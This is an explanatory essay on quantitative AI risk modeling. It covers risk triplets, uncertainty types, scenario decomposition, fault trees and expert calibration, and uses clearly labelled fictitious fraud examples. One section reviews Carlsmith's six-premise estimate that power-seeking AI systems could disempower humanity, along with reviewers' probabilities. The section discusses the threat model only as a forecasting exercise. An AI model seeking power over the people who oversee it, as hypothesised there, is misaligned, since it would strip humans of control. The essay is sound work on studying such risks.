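# Quantitative Risk Models for AI Under Deep Uncertainty

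## What a quantitative AI risk model is, and what makes AI hard to model

A quantitative AI risk model is an explicit set of scenarios, steps and numbers for computing how likely a harm from artificial intelligence is and how large it would be. The modeler takes a hazard, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, breaks it into parts small enough to estimate, puts a range on each part, and has a computer combine those ranges into a range for the harm. Most published tests of AI systems instead measure what a system can do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output, because it contains neither a likelihood nor an amount of harm.

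Such a model might estimate how much damage AI-assisted fraud will cause next year. Suppose an analyst's answer is simply "$23 billion". (The figures in this example are fictitious.) That doesn't much help a bank decide how much money to hold in reserve, because the bank needs to know how large the losses could be in a bad year. It's also unclear whether the analyst meant the most likely amount, the median or the average. And if the losses come to $40 billion, nobody can tell whether the analyst made a serious mistake, because the analyst didn't say how far off the estimate might be.

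### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

The usual starting point is a definition from nuclear engineering. For Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet (s, p, x) of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. For the fraud question, a very crude set might look like this:

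| How the year goes | Probability | Damage | Probability of at least this much damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary scams, with AI writing the messages | 60% | $5 billion | 100% |
| Cloned voices become a routine tool | 30% | $20 billion | 40% |
| Automated agents defeat banks' identity checks | 9% | $100 billion | 10% |
| Something not on the list | 1% | $500 billion | 1% |

The last column adds up the probabilities from the bottom. Plotted against damage, it gives what Kaplan and Garrick call the risk curve.

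A percentile is the value that the outcome has a given chance of not exceeding. The median, or 50th percentile, is $5 billion in this table because the first row alone holds 60% of the probability. The 95th percentile is $100 billion. A 90% interval normally runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, which here is $5 billion to $100 billion. The mean is the sum of each damage multiplied by its probability. In billions of dollars, that is 3 + 6 + 9 + 5 = 23, which is the analyst's figure. The mean is more than four times the median and matches no row of the table, and $14 billion of it comes from the last two rows, which together have a 10% probability.

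The mean is also sensitive to the damage assumed in the last row. Raising that figure from $500 billion to $2 trillion increases the mean to $38 billion but leaves the median and the 90% interval unchanged. Two analysts could therefore publish the same interval but means that differ by $15 billion, only because they guessed differently about a scenario that neither has described.

This is roughly why Kaplan and Garrick dislike defining risk as probability times consequence. On that definition, a 1% chance of losing $500 billion is the same as a certain loss of $5 billion, and hardly anyone would treat the two alike. They prefer "probability and consequence", which keeps the whole curve. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) aims for results of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages", which is a single point on the curve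 (in the table, a 10% probability of at least $100 billion). It also gives a good reason to use numbers. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damages and the next year's losses don't change, somebody can review the model, whereas a prediction that damages will rise "significantly" is much harder to check.

The row for unlisted scenarios answers an old objection. Critics of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which tried to compute the probability of a nuclear accident, complained that any list of scenarios is finite and that the dangerous ones are those nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick reply that the analyst should add a category called "other" and estimate its frequency like any other, using the evidence that nothing in it has happened yet. They add that every alternative to building reactors has unlisted scenarios too, so incompleteness can't count against reactors in particular. This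 second reply seems weaker than the first, because unlisted scenarios may not be equally likely or equally bad under each option, and there is some reason to expect more of them with a new technology. Garrick later called incompleteness the foremost criticism of quantitative risk analysis.

### Two sources of uncertainty

The range in the fraud table is wide for two reasons. Losses would vary from year to year even if the analyst knew every relevant rate exactly, and this variation is called aleatory uncertainty. The analyst also doesn't know whether the figure in the third row should be 9% or 2%, and this lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty.

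Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency from probability with a thought experiment in which we live through the year thousands of times and count how often each scenario occurs. That count is a frequency, a fact about the world. Nobody has run the experiment, so the analyst puts a probability distribution over the frequency, and the single risk curve becomes a family of curves. For example, someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and seen 5,000 heads gives a 50% probability of heads on the next toss, and so might someone who has never seen the coin and suspects that it is bent. But they would give very different probability distributions for the share of heads in the next 10,000 tosses.

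The distinction affects how to read published results. Besides the form quoted above, Murray and colleagues give another sample claim, that one can be "90% confident" that *expected* annual damage will exceed $1 billion. Expected damage is an average over the imagined years, so this claim, unlike the first, leaves out variation from year to year. It could be true even if losses in most actual years were far below $1 billion, as long as a few disastrous years pulled up the average.

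Whether an uncertainty is epistemic or aleatory depends partly on who is modeling it. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) explain in *Aleatory or epistemic?* that modelers class an uncertainty as epistemic when they see a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory when they don't. For example, a fraud ring's next choice of target is aleatory to an economist but epistemic to a detective with an informant. However, Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003) note in *Defining Uncertainty* that new knowledge can increase uncertainty by revealing that a process is more complicated than anyone had assumed.

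### What a 90% interval claims

In risk modeling, a 90% interval usually means that the estimator believes there is a 90% chance the true value lies inside it. Kaplan and Garrick make such beliefs concrete with a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. On their scale, an estimator who gives a 90% interval should be equally confident that the interval contains the true value and that a coupon drawn blindly from the basket will be numbered 900 or lower.

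A confidence interval in classical statistics is different, although its name makes it easy to read the same way. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* uses the example of a study that reports a 95% confidence interval from 0.72 to 2.88. The true value is either in that range or outside it. The 95% is how often intervals computed this way would contain the true value over very many studies, if all the assumptions behind the computation were correct. To assign a 95% probability to this one interval, the statistician needs a further assumption about which values were plausible beforehand. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* suggests that "coverage procedure" would have been a more accurate name. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, reports this confusion even among people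 with long experience.

For most AI harms, nobody has repeated samples, so intervals can only come from judgment. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a "confidence interval" for each input, and those intervals are best read as the experts' beliefs.

An estimator's beliefs can be checked only across many estimates. The estimator is calibrated if about 90% of their 90% intervals contain the true value. A single interval is weak evidence about calibration, though a miss is stronger evidence than a hit.

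Calibrated estimates can also be uninformative. If someone answers nine questions out of ten with "between zero and a quadrillion dollars" and the tenth with "between $1 and $2", their 90% intervals will contain the truth almost exactly 90% of the time, but the intervals are worthless. More realistically, an honest estimator might put fraud losses between $50 million and $5 trillion. That interval may be perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to spend $2 billion on countermeasures. Decision-makers need the narrowest interval the estimator can give while staying calibrated. Estimators are often tempted to go narrower than that, which makes their intervals overconfident.

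### Deep uncertainty

All of this assumes that somebody can supply the probabilities. The economist Frank Knight doubted that this is always possible. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved the word "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, as in insurance, and used "uncertainty" for situations so unusual that no such group exists. But he also thought the distinction has no effect on how a person acts when facing a single decision, because the person turns the judgment into odds anyway and acts on them.

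The modern term comes from work on long-range policy. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, define deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

- the model that connects the main driving forces to the outcomes;
- the probabilities of the model's inputs;
- how to value the outcomes.

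In the fraud case, one party might think losses depend on the number of criminals, while another thinks they depend on the number of automated agents. One might give the third row 2% and the other 9%. They might also disagree about whether a pensioner's lost savings matter more than an equal loss to a bank.

Deep uncertainty is different from a wide interval. A gambler who stakes a fortune on one spin of a roulette wheel faces a very wide range of outcomes but no deep uncertainty. Conversely, suppose one analyst extrapolates from past losses and gets $8 billion to $12 billion, while another starts from what automated agents could attempt and gets $200 billion to $400 billion. Both intervals are fairly narrow, but the uncertainty is deep. Averaging the two distributions would give a wide interval that includes the gap between $12 billion and $200 billion, which both analysts consider unlikely.

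Some Bayesians (people who treat probability as a degree of belief) think that all uncertainty can be expressed as probability. Kaplan and Garrick write that with insufficient data "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". A commenter on *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if you can't do better than giving each of *n* outcomes a probability of 1/*n*, that is still a legitimate distribution you can compute with.

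The objection is right that a number is always available, but that doesn't give anyone who disagrees a reason to accept it. In the fraud table, equal weights on the four rows give a mean of about $156 billion. If the analyst splits "something not on the list" into two rows at $500 billion each, equal weights give $225 billion, though only the layout of the table has changed. Kaplan and Garrick hold that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same probabilities, but the parties to a real dispute rarely have identical evidence, and disagreement about values isn't a matter of evidence.

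There is also some disagreement in the decision literature about whether probabilities can handle uncertainty about a model's structure. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel say they cannot. *Defining Uncertainty* allows a statistical treatment of structure if the modeler can characterize the error statistically. It warns, however, that considering only statistical uncertainty means assuming that the model's relationships are roughly right and that the data resemble the cases to which the model will apply. This more permissive view is probably more useful for AI. A modeler can put weights on rival models, provided that readers also see each model's results separately.

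### Where methods from reactors and aircraft strain

Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor can fail because they designed its parts. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) say the crucial difference is that analysts can specify and bound failure modes in advance in nuclear power and aerospace, but not for general-purpose AI systems working in open-ended settings. A pump has one function, but a language model can write a sales letter or a phishing letter, and its users keep finding abilities that its developer didn't test. Touzet and colleagues add that developers fit these systems to data instead of assembling them from parts with known functions, so there is no blueprint to search for weak points, and good behavior in a laboratory doesn't establish what a system will do elsewhere.

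Aviation shows what the borrowed methods can achieve in better conditions. Murray and colleagues cite the US rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,155 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Engineers can estimate this rate without waiting that long, by combining the failure rates of components that have already run for a very long time. For AI, it's hard to say what would correspond to a flight hour, let alone a component.

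AI also changes quickly, which makes this worse. A valve's failure rate stays useful for as long as factories make the same valve, but last year's fraud losses reflect what criminals did with last year's AI systems. Jackson and colleagues find a similar problem in established cybersecurity risk frameworks, which were designed for human attackers with fairly stable characteristics.

Unlike valves, people also respond to each other. When a bank blocks one kind of scam, scammers try another, customers grow more suspicious, and the police change their priorities. Publishing a risk estimate can set off some of these reactions, so the probability of a scenario depends partly on who has read the model.

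Finally, the worst outcomes have never occurred, and a few years without one are weak evidence of safety. If an AI-enabled catastrophe happens on average once in ten years, the chance of seeing none in three years is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If it happens once in a thousand years, the chance is 99.7%. Three years without a catastrophe therefore barely help to distinguish the two cases. Kaplan (1997) makes the same point in *The Words of Risk Analysis* with the example of a hundred laboratory mice. If they all stay healthy, we can rule out a high rate of illness, but we can't distinguish one very low rate from another. Biological weapons are a partial exception among AI risks because, as Murray and colleagues note, the lack of attacks in recent years does put an upper bound on the risk. But that bound covers only the years already observed, and a new AI capability could raise the risk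 above it.

Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the state of the art in AI risk modeling is, even though European rules already ask developers to use it. Attempts to establish one draw on two traditions. Engineering risk assessment contributes the practice of tracing a harm step by step from its cause, but its numbers rest on long failure records that AI doesn't have. The other tradition grew up among forecasters and in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to compare ways of doing good by their expected results. They became used to estimating ranges for quantities without data, and some of them wrote software for it, including Guesstimate, a spreadsheet whose cells can hold ranges, and later Squiggle, a small programming language. This approach can produce a range for any step in a model, even one that nobody has properly thought through.

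## Setting the question and breaking the hazard into steps

Before estimating anything, a modeler has to decide what the final number will measure. "How bad will AI fraud be?" has no answer until somebody fixes five things:

- the harm, such as money stolen from bank accounts, leaving out the cost of extra security staff;
- the unit, such as US dollars at 2026 prices;
- the population, such as customers of American banks;
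- the period, such as the calendar year 2027;
- the comparison case, such as the same year with criminals who have no AI.

One way to check the question is to imagine asking someone who already knows everything that will happen in 2027. If that person would need clarification before answering ("does it count if the bank refunds the customer?"), the question is still too vague.

The comparison case probably causes the most trouble. The baseline is the level of risk without the AI system under study, and the uplift is the increase caused by access to the system. A government that wants to know whether AI makes fraud worse can use a baseline with no AI. A developer deciding whether to release a new model should compare it with the models that criminals can already use, and the uplift might then be tiny. For one of its biological and chemical risk thresholds, OpenAI compares its models with a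 fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

Jackson and colleagues warn that no-AI baselines will get harder to estimate because attackers are building AI into their ordinary work in ways that outsiders can't see. Researchers may eventually have to measure uplift by recruiting people to attempt a task with and without AI. For scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system, Murray and colleagues point out that there is no baseline in the usual sense, since the hazard wouldn't exist without the AI.

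### Choosing scenarios

Nobody can model every way in which AI might help a criminal. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI describe each scenario by its actor, its target and its vector (the type of attack). Their example lists for cyberattacks give 560 combinations. They drop the implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military systems, and favor those that have been common in the past. From the rest, they pick scenarios where AI might make a large difference by giving attackers a new skill, letting them attack more often, or making new attacks possible. Their own cyber work ended up with nine scenarios.

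The scenarios shouldn't overlap, because adding up their harms would count the overlap twice. The sum also leaves out everything the modeler dropped, so Jackson and colleagues think many current methods give something like a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can still show which of two countermeasures helps more, but it's not much use to a developer who wants to show that the risk is below some limit. They also find no objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough, even in cybersecurity, where the lists of attacks are fairly mature.

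### Frequency, success and harm

For each scenario, the modeler estimates how often somebody tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a success does. Murray and colleagues split the frequency again, into the number of actors and the attempts each one makes, because AI could affect the two in different ways. The formula is then:

expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

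Here is how it might work for criminals who telephone a bank and pretend to be a customer. (The figures are again fictitious, and single values stand in for the ranges that a real model would use.)

| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal groups | 100 | 200 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 500 |
| Group obtains the customer's details | 50% | 50% |
| Caller then passes the bank's voice check | 5% | 40% |
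| Money then leaves before the bank freezes it | 30% | 30% |
| Loss per success | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected annual loss | $1.5 million | $60 million |

The uplift is $58.5 million. Losses rise by a factor of 40, which is a factor of 2 from more groups, multiplied by 2.5 from more attempts and 8 from better imitations of the customer's voice. This breakdown helps in choosing a response, and an estimate of the total alone would not provide it. A better voice check could remove most of the factor of 8, while suspending the criminals' accounts with AI companies might reduce the other two factors.

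Murray and colleagues generally stop splitting a hazard into steps when an expert can estimate each step and every way that AI could change the result has its own step. They leave out steps that would help an attacker but aren't essential, and steps that would fail for a reason the model has already counted. They also don't split a step if there are good data on how often it succeeds but none on how people carry it out. For example, if a bank knows that 30% of fraudulent transfers get out before a freeze, it should use that figure rather than try to reconstruct it from guesses about how quickly its staff react.

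### Event trees, fault trees and Bayesian networks

Engineers have two standard ways of drawing the steps. One, the event tree, starts with an initiating event and works forward, branching wherever something can succeed or fail. In the example with AI, 50% of attempts fail because the criminals can't get the customer's details, 30% fail at the voice check, 14% end with the bank freezing the money, and 6% succeed. A model that tracked only stolen money could easily leave out the 14%, but in each of those cases a criminal has a customer's details and can impersonate the customer elsewhere.

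A fault tree starts with the bad outcome and works backward to its causes, joining them with AND gates (every cause is needed) and OR gates (any one is enough). An AND gate uses the rule for steps that are all required:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The word "given" means that the 40% in the table is the chance of passing the voice check among attempts where the criminals already have the customer's details. Suppose they get those details mostly from people who post a lot of videos of themselves. Then they also have good recordings of those people's voices, and will pass the voice check more often than they would with bank customers in general. An analyst who used the figure for all customers, say 25%, would put the overall chance of success at 3.75% instead of 6%.

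An OR gate needs a different rule. Suppose a criminal can pass the identity check with either a cloned voice (40%) or a forged document (20%), and tries both. If the two attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.6 × 0.8), or 52%. Adding the two probabilities gives 60%, which is right only if the two methods never work on the same bank. If the forged document works only at banks that the cloned voice would also fool, the chance is 40%.

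Both kinds of tree cover only the routes somebody thought of. To allow for the rest, a modeler can add a leak term, which is the probability that the outcome happens even though every listed route has failed. It's a small-scale version of Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. A leak of 5% raises the chance of passing the identity check only slightly, from 52% to 1 − (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95), or about 54%. Suppose the bank then improves its defenses until the cloned voice works 1% of the time and the forged document 0.5%. The criminal's chance is now 1.5% without the leak and 6.4% with it, and about three-quarters of that 6.4% comes from routes that aren't in the model. Leaving out the leak is therefore most misleading when someone uses the model to argue that a system is safe.

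It's hard to say where the 5% should come from. One option is to count how many past incidents used a route that was missing from the previous year's list.

A Bayesian network is more flexible than a tree. It consists of variables, arrows showing which variables depend directly on which others, and a probability rule for each variable. In the bank example, the age of a bank's software might affect both its voice check and its ability to freeze a transfer, and a network can include that common cause. But the probability tables grow quickly. A yes-or-no variable that depends on ten others of the same kind needs 1,024 probabilities unless the modeler assumes a simpler rule. Jackson and colleagues add that standard networks can't contain loops, so they don't easily represent a bank that tightens its checks after losing money and criminals who then change their methods. Researchers don't yet agree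 on which of these structures suits which AI risk.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known use of the rule for required steps in AI risk, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), addresses a much larger question. It estimates the probability that AI systems seeking power for themselves will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilization. Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, broke the question into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming that all the earlier ones are true.

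1. *Timelines.* It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over humans: 65%.
2. *Incentives.* There are strong incentives to build such systems: 80%.
3. *Alignment difficulty.* It's much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
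4. *High-impact failures.* Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. *Disempowerment.* This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. *Catastrophe.* That loss of power is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The running product falls from 65% to 52%, 21%, 14%, 5.4% and 5.1%, which Carlsmith reports as about 5%. He would add "a percentage point or two" for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises, which amounts to a leak term.

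Small changes to the premises can change the result a lot if they all go in the same direction. Raising every probability by ten percentage points, with the last one capped at 99%, gives a product of about 12.5%. Lowering every probability by ten points gives 1.6%. It would be hard to defend 65% against someone who preferred 75% or 55%, yet the two products differ by a factor of almost eight. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he writes that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the six premises.

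Carlsmith also admits that the premises aren't precise enough for real forecasting. The premise about high-impact failures includes a dollar figure, so people could probably agree on whether it had come true. The premise about "strong incentives" has no such threshold, and critics have since argued about whether spending $1 billion a year on such systems would count.

Open Philanthropy invited outside reviews and published twelve of them with the reviewers' probabilities. Their totals ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. In 2023 Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, to assign probabilities to the same premises. The table compares Carlsmith's figures with those of two reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad, and with the superforecasters' combined figures.

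| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timelines | 65% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 44% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
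| Total the person or group gave | 5% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

I think this table is the best argument for splitting the question up. Kokotajlo and Thorstad almost agree about when such systems will be feasible and about whether losing all power would be a catastrophe. Nearly all of the enormous gap between them comes from their estimates for alignment difficulty and disempowerment. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three, which can't be seen from their total of 1%. Carlsmith read their written arguments and moved only somewhat in their direction, partly because he wasn't sure how much weight their record on shorter-term questions should get here.

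### The multiple stage fallacy

The main objection to estimates like Carlsmith's is that multiplying many steps produces low numbers whatever the subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this the multiple stage fallacy and illustrated it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while bettors on prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

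Yudkowsky thinks several mistakes usually combine. People don't really imagine that the earlier stages have happened, so the probabilities they give to later stages are too low. They treat a stage as necessary when there is some way around it. They also dislike giving extreme probabilities, so each additional stage lowers the overall probability, and a motivated skeptic can always think of another stage.

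A made-up calculation shows how much failing to condition on earlier results can matter. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was an unusually strong candidate who would pass any stage with probability 90%, and a 90% chance that he was an ordinary one who would pass with probability 45%. His chance of passing the first stage is then 49.5%, close to Silver's figure. But if he passes four stages, he is probably the strong kind, and his chance of passing the last two rises to 59%. His chance from the start of passing all six is 6%, about four times what Silver's method gives.

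Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the twelve reviewers, applied the objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain by giving every step about 50% will end up near 1 in 64 with six steps and 1 in 8 with three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspects that the format produced it. That seems like fairly weak evidence, since many honest estimates would also fall between 1.5% and 12.5%.

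Carlsmith had expected the criticism. His appendix contains a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. If he had just been writing down moderate numbers, the shorter version should have given a noticeably higher probability. However, he says he tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions, so the agreement isn't independent evidence that 5% is right.

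Soares also makes an argument that is harder to answer: the estimate may depend on which outcome, disaster or survival, is said to require several conditions. In Carlsmith's version, disaster requires six things to go wrong, so humanity survives if any one of them goes right. One could equally write an argument in which survival requires several things, such as at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research community. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which Soares doesn't endorse, the chance of survival would be 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that this version assumes survival needs all three, and that the probability of that claim "pretty clearly shouldn't be 100%". For instance, a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem. That's true, but the same check applies to Carlsmith's six premises, and Soares does think that disaster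 could come about without some of them.

Other replies defend the method. The rule for required steps is a theorem, so any error must come from the inputs or from the claim that every step is required. Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman answered that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one route was far more likely than the rest. He also wanted to see more cases of people using the method before anyone called it a fallacy. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that identified the first superforecasters, recalled that the best forecasters there used the method all the time.

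Carlsmith replies that some claims do have many parts. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities. He thinks an argument should be split where reasonable people could be uncertain about each piece separately, and that three pieces is close to the minimum for this one. He accepts that hidden common causes can link the premises, and suggests a very fast rise in AI capabilities or general incompetence in society's response as possible examples. He had also considered revising his figure for disempowerment, since a world that has already suffered a trillion dollars of damage may be well on the way to disempowerment.

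It is just as easy to overestimate the risk by listing too many routes to disaster. If there are ten alternative routes, each with an independent 10% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 65%. An author who wants a frightening number can keep inventing routes, just as a skeptic can keep inventing stages. It therefore seems sensible to estimate the total probability directly as well, and to explain any large difference between the two estimates.

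### Many narrow questions or one direct question

If a direct estimate is needed anyway, the steps may be unnecessary. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, raised roughly this objection with SaferAI in 2026, and Jakub Kryś answered for the organization. SaferAI asks cybersecurity experts questions such as how likely a given type of attacker is to complete one step of an attack with the help of an AI system that can solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. It then combines the answers in a model. Roger guessed that it would be more accurate to show the experts everything known about the AI system and ask them to estimate the annual damage.

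Roger's main reason was that the model leaves out factors that could change the answer enormously. If an attack turns out to be very profitable, many more people will try it. If companies start losing a lot of money, they will spend more on defense, and governments may step in. Experts who estimate the total can take all this into account, at least roughly, whereas multiplying actors, attempts, success rates and losses ignores it. Roger objected to deriving the total mechanically from data on narrow questions, though he wanted better data of that kind and didn't mind experts building models to explain their reasoning.

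Kryś favored narrow questions partly for practical reasons. Experts in SaferAI's workshops had told the team that narrower questions were easier to reason about, and they agreed on them more readily. He also cited the elicitation textbook *Uncertain Judgements*, which gives O'Hagan (1988), Wright and colleagues (1994) and Kleinmuntz and colleagues (1996) as evidence that people estimate better when they judge the parts than when they judge only the whole. Kryś conceded that these studies are old and might not apply to this kind of model. He also wasn't sure whether better estimates of the parts would still improve the overall estimate after the simplifications needed to combine them, such as treating the parts as independent.

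Roger thought easy agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions, because experts who agree about every part but not about the total must disagree about how the parts fit together, and using the organizers' model hides that disagreement. Kryś replied that experts who give different totals may be imagining different scenarios, and that narrow questions get them to think about the same one. Murray and colleagues list almost the reverse as a drawback of narrow questions: experts may each picture a different mechanism for a small step, so the combined estimate describes no coherent attack, whereas experts asked for the overall outcome are at least estimating the same thing. Both problems seem real, and a modeler can reduce them by asking experts to write down the scenario they had in mind.

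Roger seems right about accuracy when the connections between the parts are the most uncertain thing, as they probably are for AI-enabled crime. Reactors are different because, as he noted, estimates of their risk depend much more on the modeling. But Kryś had another argument that doesn't depend on accuracy, which is that SaferAI also wants to know where the risk comes from. A company couldn't use a single number for annual damage to decide which step of an attack to make harder. Experts could simply name what they think drives the total, but an explicit structure makes it easier to locate a disagreement, as the table of Carlsmith's reviewers shows.

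Carlsmith's reviewers also give a little evidence of how the two approaches differ. Soares got 77% from three premises and 69% from six. Ben Garfinkel's six figures multiplied to 0.4%, and he later said he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's multiplied to 44%, but he gave a total of 65%, partly because of the multiple stage fallacy. The superforecasters' combined figures multiplied to 0.2%, against a total of 1%, although some of that gap may come from combining the group's answers separately for each premise. In all four cases the longer calculation gave the lower number, but we can't tell from this which number was closer to the truth.

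Kryś said that SaferAI would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to find unrealistic parts of its models, but that it hasn't had the time or money to pay enough experts. That would be useful, but a proper test would compare the estimates with actual outcomes, not just with each other. Researchers could take questions that will have answers within a year, such as how much small firms in a given country will pay to ransomware gangs, and randomly assign experts to one of three groups. One group would estimate the total directly, another would answer narrow questions that feed into a fixed model, and the third would build their own models before giving a total. They could also split the same attack into three steps for some experts and nine for others, to see whether the estimated total falls as the number of steps rises. They would need dozens of such questions, because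 a single year's losses could make any method look good by luck.

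## Turning evidence and judgement into calibrated intervals

In the bank example, a caller with AI passes the voice check 40% of the time. A real model would need a range there instead of a single figure, and the usual starting point is a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable cases. The hard part is deciding which cases are comparable. Suppose the analyst finds three records (the bank figures are still fictitious):

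| Record | Calls that passed | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human impostors who phoned this bank before voice cloning existed | 12 of 240 | 5% |
| Crimes with cloned voices that banks reported last year | 9 of 30 | 30% |
| Test calls by the bank's own security staff with this year's software | 14 of 20 | 70% |

The human impostors provide the baseline but little evidence about callers who use AI. The reported crimes involved real criminals, but they used last year's software, and banks may mostly report the calls that cost them money. The security staff had the right software, but they also had clean recordings of their colleagues' voices, which a criminal often won't have.

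If the 30 reported crimes were a random sample of next year's calls, the 90% interval would run from about 19% to 45%. That interval accounts only for chance in which calls were recorded, so the analyst has to use judgment to account for everything else. The software has improved, which is a reason to raise the best guess from 30%. The analyst doesn't know how much the improvement will matter or how many banks will replace their voice checks, which is a reason to widen the range at both ends. They might choose a best guess of 40% and a 90% interval from 15% to 73%, which includes the rates from both the crimes and the staff tests. A consideration should shift the best guess only if the analyst can tell whether it raises or lowers the rate; otherwise it should only widen the range.

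Real records of AI-enabled harm are patchier than this. Jackson and colleagues note that incident databases suffer from selective reporting, that damage estimates for cyberattacks vary widely between sources, and that common software vulnerability trackers typically don't record whether AI played a part.

Murray and colleagues estimate risk without AI from base rates, case studies and incident reports, then have a specialist review the estimates. To test whether specialists were checking the figures, they altered three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, before sending them to one of their cybersecurity reviewers, who objected to all three. This is a good test, but it involved only one person, and catching the planted errors doesn't show that the other nine figures were right.

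### How often intervals miss

People can give poorly calibrated intervals even when they have good data. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, describe an experiment by Brown in which 31 people estimated 14 quantities, such as the US consumer price index in December 1970. Each question came with extensive historical data. People gave a range from their 1st to their 99th percentile, so about 2% of the true values should have fallen outside, but 42% did. On 11 of the 14 questions, a range from the lowest to the highest past value would have contained the true value.

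Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa of Harvard described the classic experiments in 1969 in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*. Most of their subjects were business students. Across 1,670 estimates, 39% of the true values fell outside the students' 98% ranges. Their 50% ranges were also too narrow, containing only 33% of the true values. Alpert and Raiffa also tried different wordings on separate groups. Students asked for 98% ranges missed 46% of the time. Those asked for 99.8% ranges should have missed a tenth as often, but they missed 40% of the time. Asking for "astonishingly" low and high values only reduced the misses to 38%. People seem to give much the same range whatever level of confidence the question specifies.

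Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked people to estimate ranges for quantities such as the year of the first hot air balloon flight, and tried to separate two possible causes of overconfidence. If the width of someone's ranges varies at random around the right average, the ones that are too narrow add more misses than the ones that are too wide prevent. Soll and Klayman found that this explains some of the overconfidence, but that the main cause is that people give ranges too narrow for what they know, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should be. At 40%, an answer of "30 to 50" should have been about "15 to 65".

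Expertise doesn't fix overconfidence. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) asked IT professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, for ranges on questions about both the IT industry and the university, so each group was expert on only one subject. Experts' ranges were centered closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they contained the true answer about as often as non-experts' ranges did. This is a problem for risk modeling because modelers may take a specialist's narrow range as a sign that it is reliable.

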